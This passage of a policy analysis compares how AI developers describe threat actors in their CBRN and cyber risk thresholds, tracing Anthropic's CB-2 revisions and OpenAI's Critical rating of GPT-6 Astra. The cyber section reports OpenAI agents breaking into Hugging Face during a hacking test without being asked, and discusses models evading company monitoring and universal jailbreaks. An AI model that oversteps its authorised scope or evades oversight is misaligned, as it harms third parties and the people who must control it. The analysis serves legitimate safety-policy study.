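### Skill levels at Microsoft, Amazon and G42

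Microsoft rates the risk as high if a model helps medium-skilled people, such as those with a "STEM education", and critical if it helps low-skilled people.

A second-year biology student could count as low-skilled or medium-skilled, depending on what Microsoft means by a STEM education. The student is low-skilled if it means a completed degree, but medium-skilled if it means studying a STEM subject at university. A model that greatly helped such students might therefore deserve either a high or a critical rating. Microsoft's example, like Anthropic's STEM degree, also covers any STEM subject, so a civil engineer who knows less about microbes than the student would still count as medium-skilled.

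Amazon's framework describes the actor as "a non-subject matter expert". This includes students, civil engineers and history teachers. It also includes nearly all working biologists if the subject is biological weapons, but none if the subject is biology. Amazon's baseline has no date, so it rises every year as search engines improve.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has the narrowest description, an "individual with only introductory biology experience". The word "only" sets an upper limit that OpenAI's definition lacks. A first-year biology student fits the description. A second-year student probably exceeds the limit, unless "experience" means practical work outside class, in which case the student may not have enough. A chemistry graduate who never studied biology doesn't fit, though she would be more dangerous than either student if the weapon were chemical.

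G42 also mentions "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" (fine-tuning is further training, and agentic tool use means letting a model operate other software). It's unclear whether the person with introductory biology has these skills or whether they are methods for testers. A biology student who can retrain a model to remove its refusals is much more dangerous than one who can only type questions into it. Zhang cites a 2024 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that rates actors separately on biological research and on their ability to customise models. The study also distinguishes individuals from groups. That approach would suit G42's description well.

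### Resources at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind describes the actors in its weapons threshold by their resources rather than their knowledge. In its September 2025 framework, it expects "low to medium resourced actors" to gain the most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The student is certainly low-resourced, and so is the microbiologist in Zhang's worked example, who has years of laboratory training and less than $1,000. Suppose a model could help the microbiologist but was far too technical for the student. Google DeepMind's description would fit the microbiologist, but G42's clearly wouldn't. A rich amateur would have too much money to fit Google DeepMind's description, but little enough knowledge to fit most of the others.

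There is a case for describing actors this way, because knowing how to make a weapon isn't much use without materials and somewhere to work, and a small budget rules out many of the routes that a state could take. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for "medium", and an actor's level can depend on whether equipment counts. The microbiologist works in a shared university laboratory, and would be fairly well-resourced if the laboratory counted but not if only personal funds did.

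Meta's framework of April 2026 describes actors by both skill and resources. The lower end includes "low and moderate skill actors", alone or in small cells. "High-skilled actors" rank higher, followed by a well-resourced group of them. Meta also mentions "a group with extensive resources", a phrase that doesn't specify skill, perhaps because a group with enough money can hire whatever skill it lacks.

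Meta uses separate scales for skill and resources, so it can distinguish between actors whom other companies group together. A lone chemist with a doctorate and no money is high-skilled but not well-resourced. Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and an expensive sarin programme, was both. OpenAI would call both the chemist and Aum Shinrikyo experts, while Google DeepMind would count the chemist, but not Aum Shinrikyo, as a low-resourced actor.

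The student is probably low-skilled on Meta's scale but might be moderately skilled, though the difference matters little because Meta groups those two levels together. Three students working together would count as a small cell. A student with a wealthy backer is harder to classify, because Meta's entries for large resources all refer to groups. The phrases don't specify a degree, budget or length of training that would settle such cases.

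Meta also writes that it wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". This is a useful instruction to testers, who should assume that even a student with little skill works hard and follows advice properly. A test on volunteers who give up quickly would show very little about a motivated attacker of the same ability.

The remaining two descriptions are broader still. Magic's 2024 policy refers to a "non-expert malicious actor or an expert", which covers every level of expertise. xAI's current weapons section refers only to a "malicious actor". This defines the actor by intent alone, so it includes the student in this example but not a classmate with the same marks who is just curious.

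### How far "non-expert" converges

The Frontier Model Forum claims that developers are converging on uplift to non-experts. The table shows whom each developer's least skilled actor would include.

| Developer | Least skilled actor | Second-year biology student? | Who else fits | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | Yes | People with no science; experts in other subjects | Experts in the subject, whatever it is |
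| G42 | "individual with only introductory biology experience" | Borderline | First-year biology students | Chemists with no biology; people with no science |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | Yes, because of money | Experts with small budgets | Rich amateurs |
| Magic | "non-expert malicious actor" | Yes | People with no science | Experts, whom Magic adds separately |
| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors" | Yes | Probably people with no science | Highly skilled people |
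| Microsoft | Low-skilled, below "STEM education" | Low- or medium-skilled | People with no science | Anyone with a STEM education |
| OpenAI | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Yes | Laboratory technicians; pharmacists | People with no science |
| xAI | "malicious actor" | Yes, because of intent | Anyone else who means harm | Anyone who doesn't |

The Forum's claim is partly true. Seven of the twelve developers describe a weapons actor who is not an expert. They are the six in the table other than Google DeepMind and xAI, plus Anthropic, whose example of an undergraduate STEM degree is a year or two beyond the student's level. Google DeepMind describes actors only by their resources, and the other four don't describe anyone's skill. Most developers seem to share the fear that models will let people make weapons they couldn't have made before.

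OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 set different thresholds. A model that reliably enabled second-year biology students to make a working weapon, but was no use to people who had never studied science, would reach High at OpenAI. At Microsoft it would be high or critical, depending on what counts as a STEM education. G42 would have to decide whether the students knew too much biology for the result to meet its threshold.

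Amazon's threshold refers to "a" non-expert, which could mean any one non-expert or non-experts in general. A model that can help only the students reaches the threshold on the first reading but not on the second, because most non-experts have never taken a university biology course. A broad description can therefore make a threshold very easy or very hard to reach, depending on how it is read. OpenAI's narrower definition has the same ambiguity, but its strongest and weakest novices differ less.

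The results also differ because Microsoft and OpenAI use different baselines. Even if they agreed that the student was the right person to test, Microsoft would subtract the help available from open-weight models and OpenAI wouldn't.

These differences matter most for models that can help some non-experts but not others. If two companies say whether such models provide "non-expert uplift", their claims can't be compared until each company explains which non-experts it means. The differences would matter less for a model that could guide the history teacher through every step, because it would meet nearly every description. OpenAI's ratings are even harder to compare because the company sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. Its High rating might mean that novices can make weapons with the model or that OpenAI isn't sure whether they can.

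### Radiological and nuclear actors

Many developers refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, but Zhang found that most of their descriptions of actors focus on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI classes these as a "Research Category", which means the company is still working out the threat model and how to measure the danger.

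OpenAI's description of its nuclear and radiological category doesn't name an actor. The concern is that a model could enable the creation of a radiological threat, or enable or greatly speed up the development of a nuclear threat or access to one, "while remaining undetected". Someone who needs to remain undetected might be a government with a secret programme or a gang trying to buy stolen material, and the two would need very different help.

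In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it hasn't gone further on nuclear weapons because the knowledge needed to build a working one is extensive and classified, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and the company can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. This is a good explanation for nuclear weapons, since a biology student couldn't build one with the help of any chatbot.

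That explanation is much weaker for radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and needs no fissile material or weapon design, so a small group could plausibly attempt one. But the upper two CBRN tiers in the same document mention only novices with known biological or chemical threats, experts with novel threats, and automated work on biological threats. A model that was very helpful to someone building a dirty bomb might not reach either tier.

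A single description of the threat actor for all four kinds of weapon, which some companies use, doesn't fit nuclear weapons well. Google DeepMind's low to medium resourced actors couldn't afford a nuclear programme, and Amazon's non-expert couldn't run one. The plausible actor is a state, or possibly a group that has stolen a weapon or the material for one. If OpenAI finds that a model could help with nuclear weapons, it plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government and to allow for handling classified information, so the public might never learn which actor the company had in mind.

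## How Anthropic changed its description of weapons builders

In 2025, Anthropic's weapons thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, it replaced them with two thresholds that cover only chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

Since 2024, Anthropic has removed most of its description of the person in the lower threshold and made its description of the team in the higher threshold more specific.

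### The science graduate in CB-1

When Anthropic (2023) announced its first policy, it described the people who might use a model to make biological weapons only as "terrorists or state actors". By October 2024, it was describing them as people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees. An appendix added that they had funding, up to a year of time and no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic would compare what they could achieve with full access to a model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023.

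The appendix described the actor much more specifically. A civil engineer with savings who gives up work for a year fits the description well. A microbiology graduate may not, since the degree could count as specialised expertise. The year also affects how much a model adds, because the engineer has time to read textbooks and repeat failed experiments with or without one. A model that explains in an afternoon what a book would teach in a month therefore helps the engineer less than it would help someone in a hurry.

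Anthropic acknowledged in footnotes that the comparison was "hard to make in practice" and that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It also kept a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, but it considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders could therefore read a fairly full description of the actor, but they couldn't see exactly which kinds of help would lead to stronger protections.

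The 2024 policy also contained two versions of what the actor had to achieve. In the main table, the model had to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but in the appendix, help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one was enough. A model that helped the engineer grow a pathogen but not spread it would therefore meet only the appendix's version. OpenAI's word "create" leaves it unclear whether the model must also help with deployment.

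Anthropic kept all of this in March 2025, when it introduced the label CBRN-3, and again that May. In the May change log, Anthropic explained that the danger in CBRN-3 came from many users having a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request, was more likely than theft to cause this. The company was thinking of many engineers trying at once, so even a low success rate would matter.

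In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped the appendix, along with the funding, the year, the lack of specialised expertise and the 2023 baseline. It kept only the basic technical background and its example. The company also settled on "create/obtain and deploy" and added that the weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach than it was under the appendix. A model that helped someone make enough toxin to kill one family could arguably have met the threshold in 2024, but it clearly doesn't now.

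Without the other assumptions, the threshold could be easier or harder to reach, depending on what testers assume instead. They could compare a model with the internet of 2023, or with the internet of 2026 and all its free models, which would make the uplift look smaller. They could imagine an engineer with a month or one with five years. On Zhang's scale, dropping the time limit alone raises the number of possible profiles from 500 to 2,500. The "groups" in the threshold are presumably small, because elsewhere in the same row Anthropic recommends that developers show that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

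Anthropic hasn't restored any of the four assumptions. In April, it kept the wording of this threshold in version 3.1. The change log lists only governance changes for version 3.2 and nothing about non-novel weapons for version 3.3. In version 3.4, Anthropic still describes the actor, the weapon and the help exactly as it did in February.

Losing details like the year and the baseline makes little practical difference for Anthropic's newest models, because these details matter most when a model is close to a threshold, and the company already treats several of those models as having crossed CB-1. The details would still help readers compare Anthropic's graduate with OpenAI's novice. Of the two companies, only OpenAI still gives a baseline date for its less skilled actor.

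### From state programmes to expert-backed teams

Anthropic had no higher weapons threshold in 2024, though it was working on one. It introduced CBRN-4 in March 2025. A model would reach this threshold if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". It could do so by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or dramatically lowering the technical barriers.

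The appendix described a different actor, a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists. Anthropic defined the threshold as helping such a team come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A state programme with expert teams needs less help than that. The definition also mentions only biologists, although CBRN-4 nominally covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. A test based on it would show very little about whether a model could help a state build a nuclear bomb.

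The main text of the March 2025 version excluded Aum Shinrikyo, a sect with money and trained scientists, because it wasn't a state. But the appendix arguably included a group like it, at least if the group worked on biological weapons, because the appendix described the team by its skills.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the state programme with "threat actors" and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, so Aum Shinrikyo would now count. The amount of help required also seems smaller than in the 2025 appendix, since the model only had to "significantly help" the team rather than bring it close to world-class.

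But CBRN-4 had set no minimum for the damage, whereas CB-2 required a weapon that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", a pandemic that killed millions of people. Probably no chemical weapon could cause damage on that scale, because chemicals don't spread from one person to the next, so the February wording was in effect about engineered pandemics. A model that helped a sect kill ten thousand people with a new nerve agent would have stayed below CB-2, even though the threshold's name mentions chemical weapons.

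### Replacing a specialist

Anthropic changed CB-2 again in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, and the change log for version 3.4 lists no further edits to it. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic says this means a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

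Most of the specifics are in the footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of the world's best programmes. The specialists might number in the hundreds. The word "otherwise" refers to a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so CB-2, unlike CB-1, again has a baseline tied to a date. The weapon must be able to do at least about as much harm as COVID-19.

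The definition therefore still includes the threat actor, and Anthropic describes it in more detail than before. "Millions of dollars" is less precise than Magic's $1m, but it excludes Zhang's microbiologist and makes clear that the team doesn't need a state's budget. Anthropic adds that it is interested in the kinds of team that threat actors could realistically assemble.

Anthropic now has to judge whether the team still needs the specialist, whereas under the February wording it had to judge how much the model helped the team.

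In a hypothetical case, six people with recent doctorates and $5m want to design a new pathogen. With the tools of 2023, they would need four years and a world-leading virologist to tell them which designs were worth trying. A model that cut the work to two years would be a large uplift, but it wouldn't reach CB-2 if they still needed the virologist. A model that did the virologist's job would reach CB-2, even if the project still took four years.

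There is a good argument that the second model is more dangerous. If only a few hundred people could fill the post, and nearly all of them would refuse or report the offer, most teams would never get started, so a model that halves the length of a project wouldn't help them. A model that replaces the specialist removes this obstacle for every team with enough money and ordinary scientific training, and there are far more such teams than specialists.

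The definition is less clear about which stages the specialist covers. Anthropic lists designing the agent, checking that it works, formulating it and spreading it. These stages require different skills, and a virologist who can design a pathogen may know very little about turning it into an aerosol. If the team would have needed a second specialist for that, a model that replaced only the virologist would not meet the definition. Anthropic writes that the stages apply "as relevant", so it could also decide that the team would manage some of them without a specialist.

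The threshold now gives less weight to states that have their own world-leading specialists. In March 2025, "substantially accelerating existing processes" in a moderately resourced state programme was enough for CBRN-4. Speeding up such a programme is no longer enough by itself, because the programme may already employ the specialist whom the model would replace. Someone who worries mainly about states might reasonably prefer the older wording.

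The current wording also relies on the claim that expertise is the main barrier. If much of that expertise is tacit, as Ouagrham-Gormley argues, a model could give the team all the advice a specialist would and still not replace the specialist's work in the lab. Good written advice might be enough if Brent and McKelvey are right to doubt that tacit knowledge is such a barrier. Whether a given model meets the CB-2 threshold could therefore depend on which view is right.

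### Whether the change raised the bar

Anthropic wrote in its public log that it made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days after the revision took effect, the company published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic presented the new wording in the system card as a clarification and not a substantive revision.

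The table shows the three wordings. Version 3.2 belongs with 3.0 and 3.1 because its change log lists no edit to the threshold, and 3.3 belongs with 3.4 for the same reason.

| Versions | Team | What the model must do | Minimum harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1–2.2, from March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programme; in the appendix, people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists | Substantially uplift it; in the appendix, bring it close to a world-class team | None given | None given |
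| 3.0–3.2, from February 2026 | Any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Significantly help it | Far beyond COVID-19 | None given |
| 3.3–3.4, from May 2026 | Well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

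Anthropic's description of the change is fair if the new wording is compared with the March 2025 appendix. In both, people who have recently finished doctorates use a model to do what only the best in the world could otherwise do. The company seems to have had roughly this in mind since it first wrote CBRN-4. Only the February wording differs, in that it mentions neither world-class teams nor specialists.

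It's much harder to call the change a clarification of the February wording it replaced. Some edits made the threshold easier to meet. The weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, and the team is now richer than the moderately resourced one described before, so it needs less from a model. But the required help increased, because the model must now replace one of a few hundred people rather than just give significant help.

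These edits affect different models, so they don't cancel out. The model that saves the six scientists two years would have reached CB-2 in February if their pathogen could be far worse than COVID-19, but it doesn't now. A model that replaces the virologist, but only for a pathogen about as bad as COVID-19, now reaches CB-2 and wouldn't have in February.

The change probably keeps more models below the threshold than it pushes above. Models tend to improve gradually, so they are likely to give expert teams significant help well before they can replace the best specialists. A model at that stage could cross the threshold under the February wording but not under the May wording. The critics' view that Anthropic raised the threshold seems right for such models, even if Anthropic had always meant the higher one.

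The timing also raises suspicion, since Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos 5 two weeks after the revision. An innocent explanation is that vague wording causes the most trouble when a model is close to the threshold, so a company would notice and fix it then. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing its verdict on each new model under both the old and new wording.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

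Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, before the rewrite, when CBRN-4 was still the higher threshold. Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had reached it, but couldn't confidently rule it out. This was a problem because the policy at the time called for a follow-up assessment to "confirm" that a model at the ASL-3 level didn't need stronger protections. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research, and wrote on 10 February that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

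Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the requirement that Anthropic confirm a model is below the next threshold. Instead, the company's Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months, must discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. If Anthropic is unsure, it can tell readers so and proceed.

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview that spring under the February wording. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the model's system card, records that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1. The company rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons, with the model's safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible". According to the notes, the model could also give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. The February version of CB-2 described this kind of help, but covered it only if it was for weapons far more destructive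 than COVID-19. There is no sign that Anthropic put the model above CB-2.

The hardest case is Claude Mythos 5. In the 9 June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2.

The two statements are consistent under the current wording, because Mythos 5 can give the six scientists very useful uplift without replacing the virologist they would still need.

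Under the February wording, they are much harder to reconcile. "Significantly uplift" means almost the same as "significantly help", and a well-resourced team has at least as many resources as a moderately resourced one. The only clear way to keep Mythos 5 below CB-2 is to argue that the uplift didn't extend to making and deploying weapons far worse than COVID-19. This may be true, since a model could speed up work on known pathogens but be unreliable at designing new ones. But Anthropic would have had to make that argument, and the May wording made it unnecessary.

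The March 2025 wording set different tests for CBRN-4 in its main text and its appendix. The main text required only substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme and set no minimum for the damage, so Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 comes close to describing a model at CBRN-4. The appendix required the model to bring recent PhDs close to the level of a world-class team, and a model could give significant uplift without doing that. The June determination therefore doesn't contradict any of the three wordings outright, but it follows straightforwardly only from the newest one.

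Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. It relied mostly on exercises in which specialists and non-specialists worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and couldn't reliably tell when its technical advice was sound. Outside reviewers who had only the published evidence agreed that the model probably hadn't reached the threshold, but they thought the conclusion depended too heavily on a few people's opinions. They estimated that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, with just three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

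The panel is small partly because of the wording. To decide whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, Anthropic needs people who can recognise world-leading work, and it estimates there may be only hundreds of them. Automated tests would help, but the reviewers knew of no new ones for CB-2 since the Opus 4.8 card in May. They also objected that Anthropic hadn't reported any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version to check for other dangers. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's judgement, but their agreement is fairly weak support because they couldn't see the private results it was based on.

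Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report covers the company's models up to 15 July, including the period when it made its judgement on Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, too late for the report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a model released between reports only if it decides the model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed for risks in this area. Several small improvements could therefore bring models closer to replacing the virologist without any one of them requiring a new analysis before the next Risk Report.

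## Actors in cyberattack thresholds

Suppose a five-person ransomware gang breaks into twenty companies a month, always through software flaws that are already public, then locks their files and demands money to unlock them. An AI model then lets the same five people attack two hundred companies a month, with attacks no more sophisticated than before.

OpenAI would probably judge that this model had crossed a threshold, because the model removes a limit on how many attacks the gang can carry out. Amazon almost certainly wouldn't, because its threshold concerns moderately skilled people who discover new flaws, and the gang hasn't discovered any. Meta's judgment would depend on how long the same work would take a team of human experts, regardless of who the gang is or what it can do.

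Developers' descriptions of the attacker vary more in cyberattack thresholds than in weapons thresholds, where most describe someone who isn't an expert. Amazon and Microsoft define their cyber thresholds by the attacker's skill, Meta measures the task by how much expert labour it would take, and OpenAI describes what the model can do but barely mentions who is using it.

### Thresholds based on the attacker's skill

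The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it gives "material uplift" to "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. With the model's help, this person must be able to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider misuse software) and automate their exploitation.

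The attacker in Amazon's cyberattack threshold has some training, while the actor in its weapons threshold is a non-expert. This difference may be justified because people with very little skill can already buy attack tools online. A model that helped them use one would make less difference than a model that helped partly trained people find flaws nobody else knew about.

The example of an undergraduate is of limited help because many computing degrees teach very little about attacking systems. A teenager who has spent three years entering hacking contests might understand offensive operations much better than a third-year student, who might not understand them at all. As with weapons, Amazon's baseline for cyberattacks rises as free tools improve.

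Microsoft has four levels, and describes an attacker in the top three:

- Medium: a low-skilled actor gets help with simple phishing and with choosing targets, but not with carrying out an attack.
- High: a low-to-medium skilled actor gets meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Critical: a low-skilled actor gets meaningful help to find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or a well-resourced expert becomes able to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protection.

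Microsoft's cyberattack thresholds include low-skilled people at all three levels, unlike its weapons thresholds, where the actor's skill falls as the risk rises. The level depends mostly on what these people can do with the model. The critical level also covers highly skilled actors, but not those in between. A ransomware gang is probably in between, because its members are experienced criminals but don't have the budget of an intelligence service. A model that made them ten times as productive would have no obvious place on Microsoft's scale.

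The high and critical levels also overlap. Microsoft's examples for the high level include help with discovering new zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A low-skilled person who found and used a serious zero-day with a model's help would fit the high level, but also the critical level, which includes exploiting a major vulnerability.

xAI's current wording covers nearly everyone without a measure for any of them, and Magic's undergraduate is still the only cyber attacker whose money and time a developer has put into figures.

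### Expert labour as a yardstick

In January 2026, Meta had three cyber thresholds, which described outcomes and gave some detail about the victims but did not describe the attacker. A model would reach the first if it could automate a complete break-in to a company-sized network protected by best practices, such as installing every security update and requiring more than a password to log in. The second covered finding and exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could fix them. The third was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

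Meta's April 2026 framework instead measures a task by how long it would take a team of human experts, with a threshold of about a month. This helps testers, who can time professionals on a task and then give it to the model. They don't have to recruit amateurs or guess how a criminal would behave.

Measuring a model by the specialist work it replaces doesn't show which actors benefit. If five specialists cost $15,000 a month each, a model that does a month of their work saves $75,000. That saving would matter little to a state hacking unit and might be useful to a ransomware gang. A student working alone couldn't have paid the specialists, so the model would do work the student couldn't otherwise have had done.

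It also matters which experts Meta has in mind, because someone who has studied a particular browser for five years might find a flaw in it in a week, while a good generalist would need three months. A month of work is much more dangerous if a model can repeat it against a thousand companies at the same time, and this is the difference that matters to the gang.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

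A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations.

Unlike the weapons thresholds in the same document, the cyber thresholds don't mention novices, experts or the tools of 2021. This makes "bottlenecks" hard to interpret, because attackers have different ones. The student lacks nearly every skill an attack requires. The gang has the skills but only five people. A state unit may have plenty of staff but too few previously unknown flaws to exploit in the systems it most wants to enter. A model could remove the gang's bottleneck without helping the other two much.

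The word "existing" also doesn't specify a date. If a freely available model removes a bottleneck this year, OpenAI could argue that next year's model isn't removing an "existing" bottleneck.

In its explanation of the High level, OpenAI warns of a much larger volume of "existing cyberattacks", which suggests it has in mind people who already attack computers for a living. An appendix on safeguards gives "professional hackers automating and scaling cyberattacks" as an example of malicious users. That description fits the gang very well, but it isn't in the threshold, and the framework doesn't require testers to use it.

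A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, equipped with tools, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI explains that this could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors", who might hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

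OpenAI doesn't define "unilateral actor". The term ordinarily means someone who can act without anyone else's agreement, who could be a lone student or the head of a government. It describes how many people have to cooperate in an attack and doesn't specify their skill. Skill may hardly matter at this level, since someone who only has to state a goal needs almost none.

These clues suggest that OpenAI's cyber levels order actors by skill in the opposite way from its weapons levels. For weapons, High covers help for novices and Critical mostly covers help for experts. For cyberattacks, High seems to cover helping professionals do more of what they already do, while Critical includes helping people who couldn't have attacked a well-protected target on their own.

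OpenAI also worries about the model itself at the High level, because a model that is good at hacking and can act on its own for a long time could get around the company's monitoring. Cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three threshold areas that requires safeguards against misaligned models at that level. Even so, the AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed more concern about the cyber thresholds than about the others.

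OpenAI writes that its tests should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model. An internal group approves those threat models, so the company may well have a detailed description of its cyber adversary. Outsiders can see only the references to professional hackers and unilateral actors, and would test very differently for each.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also doesn't specify an attacker. It depends on whether a model's help would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability and added up over everyone who might cause it. A model would add $1bn of expected harm if it let a thousand petty criminals each do $1m more damage, or if it gave one state unit an extra 1% chance of doing $100bn of damage.

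This is a sensible way to count, because the harm to victims is much the same whoever attacks them. But Google DeepMind can't calculate the total without estimating how many attackers of each kind there are and how much the model would help them. The threshold doesn't include these estimates, even though they determine whether a model crosses it.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. In July, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it did the same for all three models in a new family, including Luna, the cheapest. Price does not affect the rating, although a low price matters most to attackers with little money.

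GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go higher. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was at that level.

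The published evidence begins with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

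Experts then led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. It escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system attack, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

OpenAI asked what Astra could do with suitable tools, as its threshold requires. It didn't consider particular threat actors or compare them with one another. This approach has some merit, because if a model can break into well-protected systems without help, there is little point in comparing how well different threat actors could instruct it to do so.

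The argument depends on the model needing no help, though. OpenAI's threshold requires the model to work "without human intervention", but in its summary of the finding, OpenAI wrote only that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step". That would also be true if an expert had to help Astra three times. Unlike the state unit, which has dozens of such experts, the student has none. OpenAI calls the assessments "expert-led" without explaining whether the experts steered Astra or only chose the targets and checked the results.

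The threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described successes against only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. Figures for a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rated Critical, are more impressive. CNA reported in November that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that it had helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were new. These results came from professionals working with the model, so they are better evidence of what it adds for experts than of what a beginner could do.

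*Path to Astra* does mention people when it discusses safeguards. OpenAI wants to stop "malicious actors" from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it assesses as higher risk, but it doesn't describe the people behind those accounts. The other danger it plans for is Astra acting without permission, with no malicious user involved.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, and no criminal or spy had asked them to. An attack of this kind has no threat actor in the usual sense, so a threshold defined by an attacker's skill would fit it poorly. OpenAI's threshold covers it because that threshold depends on what the model can do.

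In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. But two weeks after promising the August rewrite, it still judged Astra by the two conditions it wrote in April 2025. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when OpenAI released the model on 3 September, repeats the result, again without describing an attacker.

### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

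The Frontier Model Forum's table has an entry for Anthropic, headed "Cyber Operations", that covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. The entry doesn't mention an attacker, unless "sophisticated" is meant to describe the attacker as well as the attack.

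The Forum is generous in counting this as a threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate that might later need stronger safeguards, but it set no capability level at which those safeguards would be required. Version 3.1, which Zhang surveyed in April 2026, had no cyber threshold either.

That same spring, Anthropic made one of the year's most drastic release decisions when it withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of cyberattacks. Its framework had no threshold for that risk.

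This decision is some evidence that a company will act on a serious risk without a rule requiring it to. But outsiders can't use it to predict the next decision. Anthropic might have been worried about gangs suddenly becoming able to find zero-days, or about states finding them faster, and a later model might help only one of these groups. With a threshold, critics could at least argue about whether the later model crossed it.

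Anthropic described cyber attackers more fully in its system cards. The 2025 cards set out two scenarios that the company was watching for. In one, people outside governments, with few resources and little skill, carry out much more serious attacks than they could have alone. In the other, the number of less serious attacks rises sharply. The student fits the first scenario and the ransomware gang fits the second. Neither scenario focused on state hackers, although Anthropic found some in its own investigations that autumn.

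### The Forum's advice to name the attacker

The Forum sees an emerging consensus around two cyber thresholds: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The Forum's own table supports the second better than the first.

| Company | Attacker in the threshold | Protection of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Not given |
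| Anthropic | None | Not given |
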